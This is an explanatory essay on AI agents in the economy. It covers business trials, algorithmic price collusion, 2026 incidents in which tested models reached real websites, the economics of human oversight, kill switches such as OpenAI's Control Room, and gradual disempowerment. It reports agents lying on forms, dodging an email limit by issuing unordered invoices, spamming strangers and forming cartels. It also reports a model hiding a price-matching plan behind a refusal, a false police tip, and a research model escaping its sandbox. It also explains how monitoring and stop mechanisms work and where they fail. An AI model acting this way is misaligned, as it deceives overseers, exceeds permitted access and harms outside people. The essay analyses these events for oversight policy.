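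Fable's same-day funeral programme business brought in $338, more than any of its other businesses, but also made the biggest loss of the 15, at $503. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while a human-run business typically manages about 4 per cent. At the human rate, with the same average sale, Fable's total revenue would have been about $1,640 against spending of roughly $1,710. Andon Labs concludes that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. This estimate makes that conclusion plausible, although it ignores the cost of filling the extra orders.

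The models also differed in how honest they were. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

The loss figures leave out the cost of computing, which could matter more than everything else. In another trial that summer, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The agents spent about $360 on business and $2,800 on running the models. They earned nothing from customers but affected many strangers. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 hit a limit on its outgoing email, it switched to sending invoices because the payment company would deliver those itself. It billed people $12,350 for work they had never ordered. Grok 4.5 took job seekers' addresses from a public forum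 and sent them so much advertising that one of them started a thread to complain.

Bottleneck Labs recorded every step the agents took, but it stopped Qwen only after people who received the spam wrote in. It then voided the invoices.

### What small trials can show

These trials are good at revealing unexpected kinds of failure, such as an agent using an invoice to get around an email limit, but they can't show how common such failures would be. MMM-Bench produced only 12 sales in 77 hours, in a market distorted by Christmas. That is too short a time for customers to return or for a bad reputation to reduce sales, and a business with $1,000 can't corner a market, borrow heavily or lobby a council. MMM-Bench also didn't test people under the same conditions, and many human founders would also fail to make a profit in that time.

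AI agents could still be disruptive despite these losses. A firm could replace most of its bookkeepers with agents without handing over the whole business, and an agent that fails to make money can still send thousands of unwanted emails.

Failures caused by incompetence should become rarer as models improve, but those caused by an agent's goal might get worse, because a better agent pursues its goal more effectively. Andon Labs' simulations give some sign of this. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. In a version with competing machines, it also organised a cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Less than a year earlier, people typically complained that Claude gave things away when it ran a shop.

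Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. If honesty generally reduced profits, competition would push firms towards less scrupulous models. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test unrelated to running a business, so it may have earned less because it was a weaker model in some respects. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally cartel-prone models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

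Claude Opus 5 later set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that this doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business. That caution is fair, particularly because some models can tell when they are in a simulation. Much simpler software provides some evidence on prices in real markets.

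### How separate algorithms can reach high prices

Firms used software to set prices long before they had AI agents. Economists worry that such programs could learn to collude, keeping prices above the competitive level by punishing any firm that undercuts. Human cartels usually have to communicate to do this, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that algorithms may be able to collude without communicating.

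They simulated a market in which each seller's price is set by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each price will be in the long run, given the prices everyone charged last time. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit this round + d × best estimate for next round)

Here w is the weight the algorithm gives to new experience, and d, which was 0.95 in the main simulations, is the weight it gives to the future. The last term matters most because it makes the algorithm account for how its price today will affect its rival's price tomorrow. Nobody tells the algorithm to collude, or even that it has a rival.

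An invented example with two petrol stations shows how this can produce high prices. If both stations charge a high price, each earns $100 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns $60. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns $130, while the other earns $20.

1. Both algorithms start by trying prices at random and recording the profits that follow.
2. Each discovers that undercutting can earn $130. But once both do it, both earn $60, and their estimates for low prices fall.
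3. They still try other prices now and then. Sometimes both happen to go high together and earn $100, so the estimate for staying high rises.
4. Suppose one station now undercuts. It earns $130 that day, but the other algorithm has learned to answer a low price with a low price, so both earn $60 the next day before they go back up. The undercutter has made $190 in two days, when it would have made $200 by leaving its price alone.
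5. Each algorithm ends up charging the high price for as long as the other does.

In the simulations, two such algorithms typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. To check that the algorithms were colluding and hadn't simply failed to learn to compete, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and then both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. In the standard case, the share of the cartel's extra profit that the algorithms captured fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 56 per cent with four.

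The main objection is that the software took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that never changed. No shop would tolerate random prices for that long, though a shop could train the software in a simulation first.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in about 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices much more often and reacting faster to its rivals. Profit margins didn't rise when a station with no competitor nearby adopted the software, or when only one of two competing stations did. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study. The rise began only about a year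 after adoption, which suggests that the software had to learn.

This fits the simulations well, but it doesn't show what the algorithms were doing. Stations might have changed something else when they adopted the software. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a particular station. They still had to guess which stations were using the software, and nobody outside the firms could inspect it.

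Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Their written plans suggested that they did this partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, so a business owner could easily write instructions that affect prices across the market without realising it.

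### Why inspecting one agent isn't enough

An inspector who examined one of the two petrol stations would find software that responds to price cuts and otherwise leaves a profitable price alone, as many honest shops do. The high price arises when two such programs interact, so the inspector could approve each of them and drivers would still overpay. Competition law doesn't help much because it mostly targets agreements, and there was no agreement here.

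When agents can talk to their competitors, what they say may not match how they plan to set prices. In one simulation that NeuronFeed describes, Claude Fable 5 turned down an invitation to join a cartel and wrote that it wouldn't fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Anyone who checked only its messages would have missed the plan. Open agreements can also break down quickly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

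Inspecting a single agent can still be useful. A regulator could copy Calvano and colleagues by putting a pricing program in a test market, cutting a rival's price and seeing whether the program retaliates. Retaliation alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does. It is more suspicious if prices then climb back up together, but to see that, the regulator would have to test the program against the software it competes with in practice.

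Even if each firm controls its own agent well, somebody has to watch the market as a whole. Assad and colleagues could do so because German law makes petrol stations report price changes to a public database almost immediately. Few markets have such a database, so most competition authorities lack what Chin and colleagues call sensing.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The pricing programs affected markets while doing their intended job. In 2026, several developers found that their models had affected outside organisations during tests that should have involved no one else.

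Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models were partly to blame because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

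In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, much as Qwen did with its email limit. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

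In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done no damage. Thousands of plausible false tips would be harder to handle, because an agent can write each one in seconds and a detective could take hours to rule it out.

The police had not agreed to take part in any test and had no way to supervise the model. Anthropic, which could supervise it, took two months to detect and report the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

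## Can human oversight keep pace with AI's work?

AI can often produce work, such as the false police tip, much faster than people can check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around this gap. They expect people's capacity to check AI agents' work to be the scarce resource in an economy full of those agents. Companies can buy more computing power, but they can only hire as many experienced reviewers as currently exist.

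### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the model, every task has two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A = i / K

where i is how hard the task is for a machine and K combines computing power with recorded knowledge. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. A firm gives a task to AI once this cost falls below the wage of the person who does it now.

The verification cost is what it costs people to check that a piece of AI work is right and safe:

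c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out within milliseconds that a program won't compile, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was sound. Experience lowers the cost of checking because veterans can often tell how something will turn out without waiting, but they also charge more. If one reviewer works twice as fast as another at three times the wage, each check costs 50 per cent more.

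Taken literally, the second formula probably exaggerates how hard it is to check work whose faults surface slowly. A risky tax deduction might look fine until an audit three years later, and charging $60 for every hour of that wait comes to more than $1.5 million. Catalini and colleagues count the wait because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. That responsibility has a real cost, but insurers carry long liabilities for much less than an hourly wage.

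A firm will also spend only so much on checking AI's work. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand over if they are cheap to check, but dangerous if checking them costs more than the firm will spend.

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 of an economy's 100 kinds of task, and people can afford to check 50 kinds, including 30 of the 40 that AI does. Some years later, AI does 90 kinds, and people can afford to check only 45, including 42 that AI does. The share of AI's work that people can afford to check has fallen from 75 to 47 per cent, and the number of kinds of task that AI does unchecked has risen from 10 to 48.

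Catalini and colleagues track this with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, the gap rises from −10 to +45 percentage points. They acknowledge that some AI work can go unchecked even when the gap is negative, as it does at the start of the example, so the amount of unchecked work is the better measure of danger.

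They then estimate how much of that work is harmful:

hidden harm = (1 − alignment) × unchecked share × amount of AI work

If AI does 1,000 pieces of work and 53 per cent go unchecked, no one reviews 530 of them. At 90 per cent alignment, 10 per cent of those 530, or 53, are hidden failures. Ten times as much work produces ten times as many hidden failures unless checking or alignment improves.

The model assumes that unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output, which seems too strong. In the example, 477 of the 530 unchecked pieces are fine, and whoever ordered them benefits even though nobody checked them.

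Catalini and colleagues also assume that alignment decays when checking falls behind. With the drift rate set to 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 20 per cent if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and at 56 per cent if they spend half. The drift rate is a guess. A model that nobody retrains doesn't drift by itself, so the decay would have to come from AI systems training on one another's output or from people using agents in ways that nobody has tested.

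### Why a firm skips a check worth making

Even when people could check AI's work, the firm that uses the AI may not want to pay for the checks. Suppose 2 per cent of tasks fail, and a $60 check on each task would catch every failure. Each failure costs the firm $500 and society as a whole, including the firm, $5,000. A check would then save the firm an average of $10, which is less than the check costs, but it would save society $100.

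Without the check, the firm expects to lose 2 per cent of $500, or $10 a task, so it won't spend $60 on checking. But society's expected loss is 2 per cent of $5,000, or $100 a task, so the check would have been worth $40 more than it cost. Over 10,000 tasks, the firm saves $500,000 by not checking, and society ends up $400,000 worse off.

The firm would choose to check if liability rules made it bear at least $3,000 of the damage from each failure, or if the check cost less than $10. More reliable AI would make the firm even less willing to check, because there would be fewer failures to catch, but it would also make checking less necessary. Once fewer than 1.2 per cent of tasks fail, society's expected loss per task is below the $60 cost of a check, so skipping the check is better for society as well as the firm.

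Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that firms check too little whenever they bear only part of the damage. They add that firms also check too little because careful checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, and the firm that does the checking gets only a small part of that benefit.

The firm can check a sample of tasks. Checking one in 20 costs $3 a task, averaged over all tasks, and since copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, the firm can often fix a fault in every copy after finding it once. Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 goes catastrophically wrong, a firm that checks 500 tasks has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a case.

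### Where future checkers come from

People mostly learn to judge work by doing it. A junior accountant who reconciles hundreds of accounts learns what a wrong one looks like, and eventually reviews the work of others. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, experience changes each year by

routine work + deliberate practice − d × existing experience

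where d is the fraction of experience that people lose each year, for instance by retiring or falling out of date.

Suppose the staff of an accounting firm do 1,000 hours of routine work a year and lose a tenth of their accumulated experience each year. Their experience levels off at 10,000 hours, where gains equal losses. If AI then takes over 80 per cent of the routine work, their experience falls slowly towards 2,000 hours, reaching about 6,850 after five years and 4,940 after ten. If wages stay the same, checking costs 46 per cent more after five years and about twice as much after ten. A manager who looked only at the first year's accounts would see the savings from AI but hardly any of the rise in checking costs.

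The firm could give its juniors simulated cases to practise on. If this practice taught as much as real work, 300 hours of it a year would raise the long-run stock from 2,000 to 5,000 hours. Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such practice very good, but they see a limit, because AI could learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Simulation can therefore bring people up to the edge of current knowledge but not past it.

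Some evidence suggests that the loop is weakening. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaced people's work, while employment held up where AI assisted them. This finding fits the model, but it concerns jobs rather than skill, and a shortage of good reviewers would take much longer to show.

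Experienced staff may also help to replace themselves. When a reviewer corrects an agent, the agent's developer can use the correction to train the next version. Refusing to help would achieve little, because another expert would probably do the work for the same fee. However, the corrections should also make the AI fail less often, so the need for checking should fall along with the amount of work for reviewers.

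### Letting AI check AI

Firms can cut the cost of checking by having another AI do it. Suppose an AI check costs 60 cents and catches 90 per cent of failures. The firm's expected loss falls from $10 to $1 a task, so it now checks every task in its own interest, and society's expected loss falls from $100 to $10.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may share its blind spots, as happened when Anthropic had an AI chief executive supervise an AI shopkeeper. If the checker catches only 20 per cent of failures, society still loses $80 a task. The firm would buy it anyway, because it costs 60 cents a task and saves the firm $2, and the firm could truthfully tell its customers that it checks every piece of work.

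Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking produces false confidence. In their model, it makes alignment decay much faster, but they assume the size of that effect rather than measure it. In the example, even the poor checker is an improvement, because the firm would otherwise have checked nothing. But it does harm if it replaces a good human check, or if customers trust the record so much that they hand over riskier work.

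OpenAI uses AI to help monitor its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. Staff get involved only when these systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Having people read everything would cost far more than this monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activity.

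Human oversight of AI may take more effort in the future. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Finding a problem only helps if someone can act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies weaknesses in two common remedies. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to foresee those events, but agents often work in unforeseen situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may no longer exist. An accounting firm can restore last night's ledger from a backup, but that won't reverse a payment to a stranger or undo the filing of a tax return.

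The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state. As *Regulating AI Agents* points out, the Act requires providers to design such measures but doesn't clearly require the firms that use the systems to implement them. Close supervision also removes much of the reason to buy an agent, which is that it works on its own.

Dependence on an AI makes it harder still to stop, even when the off button works. In the town whose accounting firms closed, suppose the bookkeeping agent starts making mistakes a week before the tax deadline. Leaving it on will cost its clients $100,000 in errors. Switching it off will cost them $300,000 in late-filing penalties, because the accountants who could have taken over have left or found other work. The clients will sensibly leave it on. A few years earlier, the clients would have switched it off,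 because the local firms could have taken over for $20,000.

A firm can keep an alternative to AI by retaining some staff who still do the work by hand. They would look like a waste of money in any year when nothing went wrong, and a competitor without them could charge less.

OpenAI faces an easier version of this problem in its own research jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, starting with sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model during research. Sandboxes alone have not been enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

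To be able to intervene faster, OpenAI built a system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. If the job involves an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the job is safe.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
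3. That software asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If somebody has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it. This takes at most 35 seconds from the order.
5. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses every request.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the researcher's own program may keep running after the switch is triggered, but it can no longer use the model. The switch therefore works even if the program is badly written or fails to stop when ordered.

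The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were then expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Noticing and deciding could take up to an hour, far longer than the stop itself. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

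The safety cases are also weaker than their name suggests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Still, OpenAI can tolerate a switch that refuses by default, because the jobs are its own. Pausing them is expensive, and OpenAI has said it kept a significant number of its workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. But nobody outside the company was waiting for those experiments to finish. If the same kind of switch controlled an agent that ran a town's payroll, any breakdown in the switch could leave every employee unpaid.

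### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of money or staff would make complete oversight possible. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

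Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to harm:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program P that is harmless while it runs. Write a new program that runs P and, if P ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict on the new program also reveals whether P finishes.
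4. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, and an overseer needs much less. Many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program that just adds up a column of figures will obviously stop.

An overseer can also refuse to run anything it can't prove safe. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, 900 of them safe, and a cautious checker proves 600 safe and rejects the rest. The company loses the use of 300 safe programs but never runs a harmful one. Turing's proof doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker is allowed to give up on a program. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to prove safe, instead of trying to verify whatever they are given.

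Time limits also help, because nobody needs to solve the halting problem for a program that the computer will stop after an hour. In principle, one could find out everything such a program might do in that hour by testing every possible input, but a modern AI model has far too many possible inputs to test. This practical obstacle might be just as serious as a theoretical one.

A bigger difficulty for oversight of the economy is defining "harm". A checker can only test for something that a programmer has defined precisely, and whether a bookkeeping agent harms a town depends on people and prices outside its code.

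In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, complains that safety researchers assume AI can be controlled although nobody has proved it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control that system could control weaker ones too.

This reasoning works in only one direction. A lock that stopped every burglar would stop a clumsy one, but a lock can stop clumsy burglars without stopping every burglar. Yampolskiy accepts that some control is possible in easier cases, and that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He thinks partial control isn't good enough when human survival is at stake, because a single failure could cause extinction. Economic institutions can usually survive with partial control. Banks keep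 operating despite some fraud, as courts do despite some wrong verdicts.

Yampolskiy also separates methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals, and describes the first kind as temporary at best for a superintelligence. Control Room is a method of the first kind. According to InfoCom, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now go further, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

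### The case for ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of this alarm comes from misunderstanding AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps, and the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. On this view, firms will have time to learn how to supervise AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

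Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI without trusting it completely or reading everything it does. Organisations already use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes to control people and machines they don't fully understand. For example, a bank limits its tellers' permissions so that even a very clever teller can't empty the vault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control.

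Financial markets offer an example of such controls. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped to drive US share prices down within minutes. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The market's behaviour triggered the pause, so nobody had to foresee the cause. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which was a kind of rollback. This is encouraging, but the controls worked because the exchanges could see every trade, halt trading and undo trades under set rules, and no one has similar powers over the market for bookkeeping.

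Klarna's return to hiring customer-service staff also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But Klarna had a strong reason to correct its mistake because the unhappy customers were its own. Firms have much less reason to correct failures that mostly hurt other people, like the ones in the $60 example.

Slow adoption is also a safer assumption in some fields than in others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that staff at AI companies already review only a small part of what their agents do. AI companies are unusual employers, and a hospital or a tax office will probably move more slowly. How much checking a society needs to do in a hurry depends heavily on whether other firms come to resemble AI companies or these slower institutions.

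### What a proof could cover

Checking AI's work doesn't always get harder as the work gets more complicated. Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for cases where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Finding a proof can take years, but if it is written in a suitable formal language, a simple program can check every step.

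Programmers can apply the same method to software. They state precisely what a program must never do, and then they or an AI prove that it never does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. This kind of work used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

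These proofs avoid the main problem with letting AI check AI. Nobody has to trust Claude's judgement, because the program that checks the proof isn't a language model and doesn't share Claude's blind spots. The proofs could also change the firm's decision in the $60 example, because the firm will pay for the check without any new law if a machine can do it for less than $10.

However, a proof can be quite narrow. Anthropic's proofs about one library for a type of computer chip show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show that the library does what its users need. Somebody still has to decide what to prove, and read the statement being proved carefully enough to notice what it leaves out.

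The same limits apply to claims about an AI agent's effects on the economy:

| Claim about the bookkeeping agent | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| It never makes a payment above $1,000 without a signature | A proof about the payment software |
| Its arithmetic follows the tax rules as programmed | A proof, or an automatic check of each return |
| It doesn't help to keep prices high | Tests alongside competitors' software, then market data |
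| The accountants it replaces find similar jobs | Employment data, a year or more later |
| The town can still pay for its services | Tax receipts, and a decision about which services the town needs |

Proving the first claim doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. If the agent can pay people only through one piece of ordinary software, it is enough to prove that the software refuses large unsigned payments. But the agent could get around this by splitting a $5,000 payment into five payments of $1,000. The proof would still be correct, but the firm would have to prove something stronger, such as that the software limits each day's total.

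Further down the table, the answer depends less on the software and more on how people respond to it. A proof about the agent can't establish that a displaced accountant will find work, because that depends on employers who may not have decided yet whether to hire. Making checks easier also doesn't make employment figures arrive sooner.

People can still use proofs to support such goals. If the law required an accountant's signature on every return, the seller could prove that its agent never files without one. The town would still need payroll records to estimate how many jobs the rule saved, and its voters would have to decide whether those jobs justified the higher fees.

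## Would institutions still serve people if every AI obeyed its owner?

Oversight and proofs help to make an AI system do what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system did that. They don't assume that any AI plots to take over, or that AI suddenly gets much better. AI just becomes a cheaper or better choice than a person for one role after another. Their argument has four main premises:

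1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could remove that need.
3. Competition punishes firms and governments that keep people involved anyway.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.

If all four hold, people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under, perhaps for good. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, because keeping billions of people alive and well takes a lot of resources. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this loss of influence.

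Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help people stage coups, disputes several of these steps in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Some of the paper's co-authors replied, and the exchange makes their disagreements fairly clear.

### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because most institutions stop working if people don't take part. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting does. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

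They illustrate the point with two figures for the United States: the labour share has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Wages pay for much of what consumers buy. A coffee company has to hire people and please customers who have wages to spend. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, the company would have little reason to go on making coffee.

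The state depends on people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that relying on citizens for taxes and military service made states more responsive to them. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot.

Some critics think this account overstates how well existing institutions serve people. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government action on 1,779 US policy questions between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If that finding is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and the governments that would have to respond to AI already respond poorly to the public.

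Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want, but they don't claim that institutions are just. Their argument requires only that needing people puts some limit on how badly an institution treats them. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The limit is weak, and some governments have murdered millions of people whose work they could have used. But an institution that neglects people while it needs them seems unlikely to treat them better once it doesn't, so if institutions already neglect people, the outlook is worse.

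### Poorer, or just less important?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do the tasks people would move on to. They describe two possible results, which are easy to confuse.

In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people's combined income rises from $100 to $200 while the whole economy grows from $100 to $4,000. People can buy twice as much, but their share of income has fallen from 100 to 5 per cent, so a company deciding what to build will mostly focus on the other 95 per cent.

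Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence in the countries that surround them.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers might stop making goods for customers who can't pay much. Some things would stay cheap, particularly anything that AI can produce by thinking, so people who couldn't afford housing might still have unlimited films to watch.

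GDP could grow quickly in either case, so its growth wouldn't show which was happening. The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger, because it only requires people's share to fall. Absolute disempowerment also requires that nobody with wealth or power gives people enough to live on. In the example, keeping everyone at their original standard of living would take $100 out of $4,000, or 2.5 per cent of the economy, if land and food prices didn't rise too far. One reply to Davidson accepts that rich owners or states could easily afford this, but doubts that they would always want to. They might come to prefer spending the resources on something else, such as AI systems they regard as humanity's worthy successors.

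Both results depend on the assumption that people don't really control the rest of the income. Davidson rejects this assumption because people own capital and could have AI invest it for them. He argues that if AI earned no wages, all income would go to human owners.

### What oil states can and can't show

To show that a government's need for its citizens matters, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. Such a government has less reason to listen to the public, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think profits from AI could have the same effect.

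Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on workers. A month-long general strike costs the government nearly $6 billion. If AI profits later bring in $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same strike costs it less than $1 billion. The government then has much less reason to negotiate, even though the strikers have kept all their legal rights.

The comparison is helpful as far as it goes, but AI differs from oil in ways that point in opposite directions.

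In some respects, the comparison with oil understates the danger. A ruler with plenty of oil still needs soldiers and officials, who can desert, strike or stage a coup, whereas AI might eventually do much of their work. Oil revenue also depends on customers elsewhere who have jobs and drive cars. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no such outside economy.

On the other hand, Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests a windfall does more to protect an existing autocracy than to turn a democracy into one. Norway isn't a full test, though, because it still needs its people's work and taxes their wages.

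AI also differs from oil in who owns it. Governments often own the oil in the ground, but AI profits go first to companies, which may be abroad. A government that lived on taxes from three AI companies would have to listen to those companies, which is a different problem from an oil-rich ruler's independence.

The Gulf states are also a problem for the first premise. They rely heavily on foreign workers, who have very little political say. Being needed evidently isn't enough to give people influence; they must also be able to withhold their work without being deported, jailed or replaced. AI could weaken workers' bargaining position by making them easy to replace, but laws on strikes and residence had a large effect on it long before AI.

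### Why keep people out of the decision?

The third premise explains why firms might hand over decisions even if their managers would rather not. Suppose two wholesalers use equally good AI to choose suppliers. The first lets the AI place orders immediately, and each crate costs it $100. The second has a manager approve every order, which raises the cost to $104. If competition pushes the selling price down to $103, the first makes $3 a crate and the second loses $1.

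The result would change if the manager caught mistakes worth more than $4 a crate. But as with the $60 check, oversight that mainly benefits other people can cost a firm more than it saves, and keeping it then puts the firm at a disadvantage against its competitors.

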